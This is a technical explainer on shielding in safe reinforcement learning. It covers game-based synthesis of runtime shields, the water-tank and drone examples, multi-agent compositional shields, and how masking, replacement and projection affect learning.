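# Shielding in safe reinforcement learning, and how it extends to systems with several operating modes

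## Reinforcement learning, safety specifications and the idea of a shield

Shielding is a method for keeping a reinforcement learning agent safe, both while it learns and once it is in use. A shield is a runtime component that restricts or corrects the agent's actions so that a stated safety requirement holds. Engineers usually compute it beforehand from a formal statement of what must not happen and a model of the agent's environment. The shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation, but the agent otherwise learns its task much as it would without one. Researchers first tried shielding on computer games and have more recently applied it to robots and autonomous driving.

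### Reinforcement learning and its model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Whatever it acts on is called the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, uses the example of a delivery drone. At each step, the agent observes the current state, which here is the drone's position on a grid laid over a city. It then picks an action, such as flying one cell north, and receives a numerical reward. The reward is positive for reaching the destination, slightly negative for every step on the way, and more strongly negative for a collision. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent has to find a good policy by exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and it must balance this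 against exploiting the actions that have worked best so far.

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In the drone's city, flying north from cell 4A leads to cell 4B with probability *p*, but a southwest wind carries the drone into the building at cell 5B with probability 1 − *p*. The agent does not know these probabilities when it starts. Its goal is a policy that maximizes the expected return,

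$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The expectation sign matters a good deal for safety. A rare disaster and a small gain on every flight go into the same average, and the small gain can win.

### Why a penalty does not rule an action out

Subtracting points when the drone hits a building is not enough to prevent crashes. During training, an agent that starts without knowledge of its surroundings learns about the penalty by crashing. After training, an optimal policy will still risk a crash if doing so raises its expected total reward. Suppose a shortcut between two buildings saves 2 points of flying time but ends in a crash once in a hundred flights, and a crash subtracts 100 points. The shortcut gains 2 points and loses an average of 1 to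 crashes, so taking it is the correct solution to the problem the agent was given.

Published reward functions have contained this sort of mistake in crude form. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, computed what nine of them would award to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and to a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. The researchers then worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same, by solving

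$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

for *p*, where *G* is the total reward of a trip. Not one of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a driver who crashed about 2,000 times as often. These were research prototypes, one of them a racing game, so the figures say nothing about cars on the road. They do show how far a plausible-looking penalty can sit from what its designers would have wanted.

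One reason to keep penalties mild is that if the penalty for crashing is too large, an agent that crashes often early in training may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. This is sensible, but it makes the penalty smallest when the agent is most likely to crash.

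Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that in a deterministic system, any sufficiently large finite penalty for failure makes every optimal controller safe wherever safety is possible, without reducing its performance on the task. The proof assumes an upper bound *T<sub>f</sub>* on how long the system can continue before failing once failure has become unavoidable. The sufficient penalty grows with 1/γ<sup>*T<sub>f</sub>*</sup> because discounting reduces the effect of later penalties. With γ = 0.9 and a failure that may take fifty steps to occur, this factor is about 194. Designers often cannot compute the minimum penalty because it depends on dynamics they do not know exactly. The theorem also does not cover controllers that are still being trained.

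The result also no longer holds once the designer tolerates some risk. Massiani and colleagues give a small example with one safe action and one that earns a reward but leads to failure, where the best policy within the risk limit takes the unsafe action with probability 0.1. The optimal policy always takes the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the score doesn't guide the learner to the right one.

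Two demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrate this. In the first, a second drone tries to ram the agent's drone. An unshielded agent with a collision penalty eventually learned to dodge it and earned about as much reward as a shielded agent, but it had collisions while learning. The shielded agent had none and learned in a fraction of the time. In the second demonstration, wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. The unshielded agent with a collision penalty settled on the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, where it had a relatively high risk of hitting one.

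### Constraining the average cost

A second approach takes safety out of the reward. The designer defines a separate cost *c* for undesirable states and actions and sets a budget ξ. In the notation of Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent maximizes its expected return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,h}\,c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \xi,$$

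where π is the policy, *H* the length of an episode and γ<sub>c</sub> a discount factor for the cost. This removes the awkward business of pricing a crash in units of delivery time. What it limits, though, is an average. Say the cost is 1 for every step in a no-fly zone, without discounting, and the budget is 0.1 per flight. A policy that strays into the zone for a single step on every tenth flight meets the budget. So does one that spends a hundred steps there on one flight in a thousand.

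Other formulations are closer to what people usually mean by safe. A chance constraint limits the probability that the drone enters the zone at all during a flight, while an almost-sure constraint requires a limit to hold with probability 1. The probability of at least one visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits, so a limit on the expected number also caps the probability, but only loosely. Under the second policy above, the expected number is 0.1 and the probability is 0.001.

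Safety is harder to ensure during training. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this family generally do not keep the constraint satisfied throughout learning. With their own algorithm, if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy stays within a margin of the constraint. The margin shrinks as the agent collects more trial runs per update and as its estimates become less biased, but the probability that this guarantee holds falls linearly with the number of updates. The team trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone this way, though some assumptions of the theory did not hold in the practical implementation.

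Unlike a shield, this guarantee needs no model of the environment, but it covers a policy's behavior across many runs rather than the specific action the drone is about to take. Conversely, Mestres and colleagues argue that filters on individual actions can secure the system as a whole but do not directly solve the problem of finding the best policy within the constraints. Both criticisms are fair. Designers can check each action if they have a trustworthy model of the hazards; otherwise, they have little choice but to learn from samples.

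### Safety and liveness

Checking whether an action is safe requires a specification of what counts as a violation. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that a drone never collides. By definition, any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that the drone eventually reaches its target. A violation of this property can't be established after any finite number of steps, because the drone might still arrive.

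These properties are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the two examples become G ¬collision and F target. Safety properties can also involve durations, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Even "reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because once 30 minutes have passed without reaching the target, nothing that happens later can satisfy it.

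Shields mostly enforce safety properties such as "never collide", because there is a last moment at which intervention can still prevent a violation. "Eventually arrive" has no such moment, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that any intervention may be premature, because the agent might have arrived without it. A shield can still keep the drone out of states from which arrival is impossible, for instance by stopping it from draining its battery. This ensures arrival only under assumptions about the agent, such as that it tries every permitted action from time to time. A parked drone satisfies "never collide", so the reward has to give the agent a reason to fly.

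### The shield, before or after the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal-logic safety specification during both learning and execution. They use a shield to do this, and require it to enforce the specification while interfering as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety. A shield is maximally permissive if it never interferes with an agent that already meets the specification.

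A shield must exclude every state from which reaching an unsafe state is already unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge, so checking only whether the next state is unsafe would come too late. Computing the states to exclude amounts to solving a game between the agent and a hostile environment. The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can choose actions that keep the system safe whatever the environment does.

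Now put the drone two cells west of a long north–south wall, in a wind that may carry it one cell further east than it intended. Flying east could end in the wall. Flying north, south or west could not, and would leave the drone somewhere it can still retreat from. One cell closer to the wall, only west would remain. A shield can use this information in two places:

- A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses. It supplies the list of allowed actions, here north, south and west, and the agent picks the one it rates highest.
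- A post-shield acts after the agent has chosen. If the agent picks north, north goes through. If it picks east, the post-shield substitutes a safe action, say north.

An intervention is any step at which the executed action differs from the one the agent would have taken without the shield. Neither arrangement requires knowledge of how the agent works, so the same shield can guard an untrained network and a trained one. The guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate. If the model omits a building, the shield will not prevent the drone from flying into it. Where no action is safe, no shield exists for that requirement, and the practical remedy is to lower the requirement.

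### From supervisors to shields

The idea of a component that only forbids actions is older than its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems, such as manufacturing cells, that move from state to state as events occur. A supervisor watches the events and can disable only the controllable ones. Disabling all of these would often satisfy the specification trivially, so the theory looks for the supervisor that permits the most behavior within the specification, which is the origin of the term "maximally permissive". The work met with indifference and some hostility, according to Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*. One reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A more lasting objection was the large number of states, which is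 also a problem for shields. Ten machines with five states each already have nearly ten million joint states.

The word "shield" in this sense dates from 2015, when Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced it in *Shield Synthesis* for hardware designs too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use complex optimization, but it must never give both roads green at once, and it must give both red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it breaks one of these rules. It must make the correction immediately, since a traffic light can't pause until the next input arrives. A supervisor in the usual sense disables some events and leaves the choice among the others open. A pre-shield is close to this, while the 2015 shield, like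 every post-shield, also replaces what it rejects.

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues extended the construction to reinforcement learning and added a model of the environment so that the shield could plan ahead. Others developed related ideas independently, including Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, who used a theorem prover. A 2022 survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, describes, among other things, shields for 31 Atari games with a total of 43 safety properties. The 2025 review by Könighofer's group appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a general magazine for computer scientists.

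### One model, one requirement

A classical shield sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, and engineers compute it for one model of the environment and one safety specification. The argument that a shielded agent still learns properly also assumes that the shield's restrictions and corrections stay fixed over time. Könighofer and colleagues observe that the environment and the shield then form another MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on MDPs converges here too.

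Real systems do not always meet these conditions. Near a wall, it may be better to slow the drone down than to forbid a direction outright, so the shield must be able to intervene by degrees. The drone's operating mode may also change in mid-flight. A damaged rotor changes how the drone responds to commands, a newly closed airspace changes what counts as safe, and an operator may decide that the drone should only propose routes. A shield computed for the old mode can permit an action that is dangerous in the new one. It can also have let the drone reach a state where no safe action is left after the change. The question is what must be added to a classical shield for it to give guarantees when control is graded or the mode changes.

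## How a shield that rules out violations is computed

To compute a shield with an absolute guarantee, engineers turn the model and the safety specification into a game and find its winning region. The shield then permits exactly the actions that keep the system inside this region.

### From a model and a requirement to a game

The model can leave out most features of the agent and its environment. Temperature and destination don't affect whether a drone hits a building, so *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends dropping such features. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that used raw screen images to play the submarine game *Seaquest*, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. For a simulated car that had to avoid walls, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

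The model must be a conservative abstraction, meaning that it includes every possible behavior of the real system and may include some that never occur. It drops the probabilities of the MDP. For each state *s* and action *a*, it keeps only the set *T*(*s*, *a*) of possible next states, so a rare gust of wind counts as much as a common one.

Physical systems usually have infinitely many states, so tools divide these into a finite number of cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that does this for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a bouncing ball. No algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable for such systems in general. The tool approximates the answer and tests a finite number of states in each cell, so the result is less certain than for a system with finitely many states.

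The specification is translated into an automaton, a state machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as a violation occurs. The rule "never collide" needs one ordinary state and the error state. A rule such as "an opened valve stays open for three seconds" needs a few more states to track how long ago the valve opened.

Engineers then pair each state of the model with each state of the automaton. In this product, every violation means reaching an error state, even if the violation depends on what happened several steps earlier. The product defines a two-player safety game. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. An agent that can avoid the error states even in the worst wind the model allows is also safe in real wind.

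In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the game moves to a "paradise state" if the real environment does something that the model excludes. The agent wins automatically in that state, so it only has to be safe in environments that fit the model.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The algorithm maintains a set of dangerous states. At first this contains only the set *U* of unsafe states. In each round, the algorithm adds every state in which each available action gives the environment some way into the set:

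$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{\,s:\ T(s,a)\cap D_i\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every action } a\,\}.$$

The set can only grow, and there are finitely many states, so eventually a round adds nothing. The algorithm has then reached a fixed point. The states outside the set form the winning region *W*, and the shield allows

$$\text{allowed}(s)=\{\,a:\ T(s,a)\subseteq W\,\}.$$

Pre-shields and post-shields both work from this list. If the initial state turns out to be dangerous, no shield exists.

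A standard implementation avoids scanning the whole graph in every round, which would be slow. For each state, it records which actions are still safe. When a state becomes dangerous, the algorithm visits only that state's predecessors and removes the actions that could lead into it. A predecessor with no actions left also becomes dangerous. Since the algorithm can remove each action in each state only once, the running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

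### A tank that must not overflow or run dry

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way it has to learn. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters a second, and a closed one lets in nothing. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, with X for "at the next step", the rule for opening is

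$$\mathrm{G}\big((\text{close}\wedge \mathrm{X}\,\text{open})\rightarrow \mathrm{XX}\,\text{open}\wedge \mathrm{XXX}\,\text{open}\big).$$

An automaton can encode the valve rules in six states. The valve is either open or closed, and in each case it must hold its setting for two more seconds, for one more, or not at all. Six valve states and 100 water levels make 600 combinations. Adding one error state and one paradise state gives 602, which matches the number of states Alshiekh and colleagues report for the game.

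For overflow, the algorithm counts in whole liters and treats a level of 100 as unsafe. The first round adds to the unsafe set the states with 98 or 99 liters in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second, because 2 liters may flow in during that second and none out. Closing the valve early would break the three-second rule. The second round adds the states with 96 or 97 liters in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds.

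Now suppose the valve is closed and the tank holds 94 liters. Opening the valve could bring the level to 96 liters with the valve required to stay open for two more seconds. That state is dangerous, so the shield blocks the action. The state with 94 liters is not dangerous, because the agent can leave the valve closed. At 93 liters the agent may open the valve, since three seconds of maximum inflow bring the level to only 99. The shield therefore blocks opening at every level above 93, which can be as early as three seconds before a possible overflow.

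The same reasoning applies when the tank level is low. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the tank can lose up to 3 liters. The shield allows closing only when the tank holds at least 4 liters, so that at least 1 liter remains.

Whether an action is safe depends on the automaton's memory as well as the water level. At 95 liters, a valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open, because the agent can still close it in time, but the agent may not open a closed valve. A rule based only on the water level would treat both cases alike, so it would be either too strict or unsafe.

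The shield also blocks actions that would often be harmless. Opening the valve at 94 liters may do no harm if someone is running a bath, but the shield blocks it because the model allows for an outflow of zero. Computing the shield took less than a second.

### Why no violation occurs and no safe agent is stopped

The first guarantee is that a shielded agent never violates the specification, no matter how it chooses among the actions the shield allows. Suppose the current state is in the winning region. Then at least one action leads only to states in the winning region, since otherwise the algorithm would have marked the current state as dangerous. The shield allows only such actions, so the next state is also in the winning region. By induction, so is every later state, and the winning region contains no unsafe states.

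The second guarantee is that the shield never interferes with a safe agent. If the shield blocks action *a* in state *s*, the environment can respond to *a* by moving to a dangerous state that the algorithm added in some round *i*. From there, by construction, the environment can answer each further action by moving to a state added in an earlier round, so it can reach an unsafe state within *i* steps. An agent that takes *a* in *s* is therefore unsafe in at least one environment that fits the model. Alshiekh and colleagues state this in terms of probability. Whenever their shield blocks an action, there is an MDP, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which that action would lead to a violation with nonzero probability, whatever the agent did afterwards.

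"Safe" here means safe in every environment that the model allows, which limits the second guarantee. If the real tank always loses at least half a liter per second, opening the valve at 94 liters raises the level to at most 98.5 liters. An agent that had learned this could open the valve safely, but the shield would still block it. A coarser model reduces the computation needed to build a shield, but the shield then blocks more actions that are harmless in reality.

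### Why safety has a single best shield and liveness does not

Many shields can enforce the same safety specification. A shield that permits only one safe action per state prevents every violation, but it leaves the agent nothing to learn. The most permissive shield is the union of all shields, which Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) describe in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. It permits an action in a state if any shield permits it there. The union is still safe because every action it permits leads back into the winning region, which is enough to satisfy a safety specification. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves the corresponding theorem for pre-shields. With post-shields, the designer can still choose which safe action replaces a blocked one.

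This reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose a drone must eventually deliver its package. It can leave at once, wait one minute, or wait a thousand minutes, and each plan succeeds. A shield that permitted every action in all such plans would have to permit waiting after every minute, so the drone could wait forever.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz proved in *Permissive strategies* (2002) that this obstacle is general. They suppose that some infinite path stays within the winning region but fails the specification, like the drone that never leaves. For any finite stretch of that path, some successful strategy follows the stretch and then turns to the goal. A strategy that allowed everything these strategies allow would allow every finite stretch, and therefore the whole path, which fails. So a single most permissive strategy exists only if every path inside the winning region succeeds, in which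 case the game is essentially a safety game.

Bernet and colleagues offer a weaker substitute, a strategy that covers all successful memoryless strategies, whose choices depend only on the current state. To find it, they add counters that limit how often the system may pass through undesirable states before it makes progress. Exceeding a limit counts as a violation, so the problem becomes a safety game, though it may be exponentially larger. Replacing "eventually arrive" with "arrive within 30 minutes" is a simple version of the same step.

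Another approach describes a whole family of strategies with a "template", a set of conditions on the infinite run. A template in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) might require that a system that keeps returning to a junction also keeps taking one of the roads toward the goal. The safety part of these templates is maximally permissive, but the liveness part need not be. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026), which treats games where both players move at the same time, gives examples of successful strategies that its templates exclude.

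Although liveness gives a shield no last moment at which to intervene, *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) builds a post-shield on such templates. The shield nudges the agent toward its obligations with a strength the operator can adjust, rather than simply permitting or blocking actions.

### The size of the game

The time needed to compute a shield is linear in the number of states and transitions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable takes 100 values, three variables give a million states and five give ten billion. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but real applications may need far more. It is therefore very important to drop features that are irrelevant to safety.

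The specification can add to the problem. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) notes that, for common classes of task formulas, the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In practice, short safety rules like those for the valve produce small automata, and the environment model is usually the larger factor. Binary decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a large graph once, can help with both if the graph is regular enough.

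### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

A car one meter from a wall is safe if it is parked and doomed if it is moving fast. A model whose states record only positions can't tell these cases apart, and designers have usually added speed to the state by hand. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give a systematic method for requirements on speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and further derivatives. They compute these quantities from successive positions. With a time step of 1, the speed is $s_t-s_{t-1}$ and the acceleration is $s_t-2s_{t-1}+s_{t-2}$. In general,

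$$\partial^k_t=\sum_{i=0}^{k}(-1)^i\binom{k}{i}\,s_{t-i}.$$

Suppose a car on a one-dimensional grid has just moved 6 cells and can change its speed by at most 2 cells per step. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will move another 4 cells and then 2 more before it stops. If there is a wall anywhere in those 6 cells, the car is in a dangerous state, although its current position is safe.

A requirement of order *k* concerns *k* + 1 successive positions. If each state of the game contains the recent positions, the requirement becomes an ordinary safety condition and the usual backward algorithm applies. Cano and colleagues show that the shield needs to store only *k* positions, because the last one is the possible next position being checked. They also prove that for *k* ≥ 2, storing fewer than *k* positions is not always enough. In their counterexample, the environment reveals a bit,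 the system passes through a corridor of identical cells, and the controller must then reproduce the bit. By then, a shield with a shorter memory has stored only corridor cells, which don't indicate what the bit was.

The method keeps the classical definitions of the winning region, the two guarantees and maximal permissiveness. Cano and colleagues note that general automata techniques could already handle such requirements. The contribution is a convenient specification language, an exact figure for the memory and a faster algorithm.

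The basic algorithm takes time proportional to $|S|^{k+1}\cdot|A|$, where $|S|$ is the number of positions and $|A|$ the number of actions. The faster algorithm first solves the game for position alone, then adds the speed limit, then the acceleration limit, and so on. At each level it skips every history that was already losing at the previous level. It produces the same maximally permissive shield as the basic algorithm.

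The level-by-level method saves more time when the lower levels exclude more candidates. On one grid of about 540 by 120 positions, with limits on derivatives up to the fourth, it discarded roughly 90% of the candidates and finished in 24 seconds, while solving the top level directly did not finish within the minute allowed. On a grid of the same size with a higher top speed and looser limits, the level-by-level method could not discard any candidates, and neither method finished within a minute.

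### One shield for each agent

The number of variables rises fastest when several agents share an environment, since each has its own position and speed. Brorholt and colleagues compute a small shield for each agent instead of solving the joint game. Their main example is a platoon of ten cars, in which the front car drives unpredictably and an agent controls each of the other nine. Every second, each agent chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 meters.

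For most cars in the line, no shield can guarantee a safe distance from the car ahead without assumptions about the car behind. A car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and a collision brings it to a standstill, after which it can't control its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues solve this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for one component may rely on what another component has been shown to guarantee. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumptions. The next car's shield can be computed on the assumption that the rearmost car never hits it, and so on up the line. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, because the division of responsibility is already built into their shields.

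Computing a separate shield for each car saves a lot of time. For a platoon of three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a single central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 meters, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full distance range, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the nine controlled cars can all use copies of it because they face the same problem.

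In a second example, ten connected units of a chemical plant pass material to one another. No unit may overflow, and the last two must never run dry. One of these two cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier can't always meet demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore made the specification stricter by requiring that no unit run dry, and computed all the shields in less than a second. They chose these guarantees by hand and call finding them "an art". The guarantees must also follow a fixed order, because the proof could be circular if two agents each relied on the other's guarantee.

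Separate shields can also rule out the best joint behavior. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. A central shield permits the other three combinations. Separate shields that make no assumptions about the other agent must forbid both agents from choosing 1, because that choice is unsafe if the other agent also makes it. If the highest reward comes from the first agent choosing 1 and the second choosing 0, the agents can never earn it under separate shields.

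Adalat and colleagues restore this option with a contract that obliges the second agent always to choose 0, which leaves the first free to choose either. They check all the promises in a contract at once, using a fixed-point computation, so the proof stays sound even when agents rely on one another in a circle. The opposite contract, which binds the first agent and frees the second, is equally safe. Their union is unsafe because it would let both agents choose 1. So the argument that a central shield has a unique most permissive form doesn't apply to separate shields, and one of the contracts has to be chosen. Adalat and colleagues leave this choice to a learning algorithm, which tries out contracts that have already passed the safety check and favors those that earn the team more reward.

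## Masking, replacing and projecting actions, and the effect on learning

Solving the safety game gives a set of allowed actions for every state, but engineers still have to decide how to restrict the agent to that set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three methods. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so it is a pre-shield. Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for some safe action, and projection swaps it for the nearest safe action, so both are post-shields. All three prevent the same violations, but they differ in which safe actions the agent gets to try and what it learns from them.

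### Discrete and continuous actions

Masking is the natural choice for discrete actions, such as the drone's four directions. The shield gives the learning algorithm a list marking each direction as allowed or forbidden, and the algorithm sets the probability of the forbidden ones to zero. Two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept such a list. Könighofer and colleagues note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that masking can be hard to add to other algorithms. Masking also requires the shield to check many actions in each state, because the agent can only try actions that the shield has verified.

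Replacement works for both discrete and continuous actions and needs only one safe action. The shield can pick that action at random from the safe set or take it from a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Q-learning makes ranking easy because it estimates the long-term reward of every action in every state. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the safe action with the highest estimate.

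Projection needs a distance between actions. Speeds and steering angles have one, but it makes little sense to ask whether north or south is closer to east. If the agent proposes *a* in state *s*, the executed action is

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert \hat a-a\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat a\in\text{allowed}(s).$$

Projection leaves a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action. With straight-line distance, the nearest safe action is unique if the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Engineers often describe the safe set with barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach danger, or by predicting the system's motion several steps ahead.

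Suppose a drone in a corridor can fly sideways at any speed from −5 to 5 meters per second, but only speeds from −3 to 3 are currently safe. If the agent proposes 4, projection executes 3. A failsafe controller might execute 0, and random replacement could execute any speed from −3 to 3.

Krasowski and colleagues also propose a mask for continuous actions, which shrinks the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. A proposal of 4 becomes 2.4, and a proposal of 2 becomes 1.2 although 2 was safe. The agent can still reach every safe speed by proposing a higher one, but the method requires both ranges to have the same center. If the safe speeds ran from −1 to 3, the agent could use only −1 to 1.

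The choice of method affects how the agent explores. If the upper safe limit is 3, projection turns every proposal above 3 into 3, so the agent tries the edge of the safe range far more often than the interior. Similarly, with a failsafe controller, the agent tries the action the controller selects far more often than other safe actions. Random replacement spreads the replaced trials evenly over the safe set, which favors exploration over exploitation. Masking keeps the agent's own way of exploring but restricts it to safe actions.

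### Which action gets the credit

A learning algorithm improves the policy using records of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. When the drone's agent proposes east and the shield substitutes north, the next state and the reward result from flying north. The designer has to decide which action to record.

If the shield replaces east with north but the proposed action is recorded, the agent learns that proposing east earns the same reward as flying north. This is true as long as the shield is there, but it gives the agent no reason to stop proposing east, so the shield keeps intervening.

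If the record contains the executed action, the agent correctly updates its estimate for north but leaves its estimate for east unchanged. If the estimate for east is too high, the agent can keep proposing east indefinitely. Recording the executed action also causes problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy generated the data, because the shield may have executed an action that the policy would almost never choose. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

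Krasowski and colleagues describe two further options. The algorithm can record the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or it can store one record for the executed action and another for the penalized proposal. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action. A mask over discrete actions avoids the problem, because the drone always executes the action the agent chooses.

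Projection adds a difficulty, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. In the corridor, proposals of 3.5, 4 and 5 all become 3 and earn the same return. Many algorithms for continuous actions improve the policy by estimating how the return would change if the action changed slightly. For positive proposals, the executed speed is min(*a*, 3), which has slope zero above 3, so the algorithm gets no signal to lower a proposal of 5. With several action variables, the algorithm loses slope information only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

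Markgraf and colleagues compare two designs. The first treats the projection as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The critic, which estimates the return from each action, has to learn the projection's effect from data. The second makes the projection the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm differentiates through it, which takes more computation. Under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable return. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm in the second design, where the zero slope enters the update directly.

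The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Subtracting *c*·|*a* − *a*<sup>safe</sup>| from the reward makes the return fall with slope −*c* for proposed actions above 3, which pushes proposals back toward the safe range. When both designs used suitable remedies, the second matched or outperformed the first in a range of environments.

### When learning still converges

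As noted earlier, an algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges under a fixed shield. If σ(*s*, *a*) is the action that a post-shield executes when the agent proposes *a*, the agent in effect learns in an MDP with

$$T'(s'\mid s,a)=T\big(s'\mid s,\sigma(s,a)\big),\qquad r'(s,a)=r\big(s,\sigma(s,a)\big).$$

The replacement may be random, as long as its probabilities stay the same. The agent must also observe everything that the shield's decision depends on. For example, the water-tank shield tracks how long ago the valve moved, so to an agent that sees only the water level, the shield would seem to block an action sometimes and allow it at other times at the same water level.

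A shield that changes with the operating mode breaks this condition. For example, a shield might let the drone fly east from a certain cell in normal operation but substitute west when a rotor is damaged. If the agent observes only its position, σ then has two values for the same state and action. The agent's estimate for "east" becomes an average of the two outcomes, weighted by how often each mode occurred in recent training. This average may be wrong in both modes, and it changes whenever the mix of modes changes.

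Adding the mode to the agent's state makes the argument valid again if the agent can observe the mode and the probability of a mode change depends only on the current state and action. The agent must then learn each mode separately, and it gets little experience of rare failure modes.

Gradual adjustments to the shield cause the same problem. Könighofer and colleagues mention that probabilistic shields have the advantage of being able to tighten or relax their risk threshold as the agent improves. The convergence argument does not cover the period when the threshold is changing. It also does not cover the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs*, which changes as new data arrive.

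A shield can keep an agent safe even if learning no longer converges, because its guarantee covers each action, whatever the agent has learned. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) presents a shield that adapts to new observations during operation. No shielded agent reached an unsafe state in the experiments.

### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection on two simulated control tasks. One was to balance an inverted pendulum, and the other was to stabilize a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each and gave every method the same set of safe states.

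On the quadrotor task, the unshielded agents violated the safety limits during training, and the shielded ones never did. Averaged over the five algorithms, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, although it is the simplest method. It also intervened less often than projection.

How credit was assigned made a considerable difference. For both replacement and projection, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and these agents outperformed the average of the unshielded ones. Recording the executed action helped with projection but reduced the reward with replacement, which conflicts with the general advice to credit the executed action. However, these averages combine on-policy and off-policy algorithms, which should respond differently.

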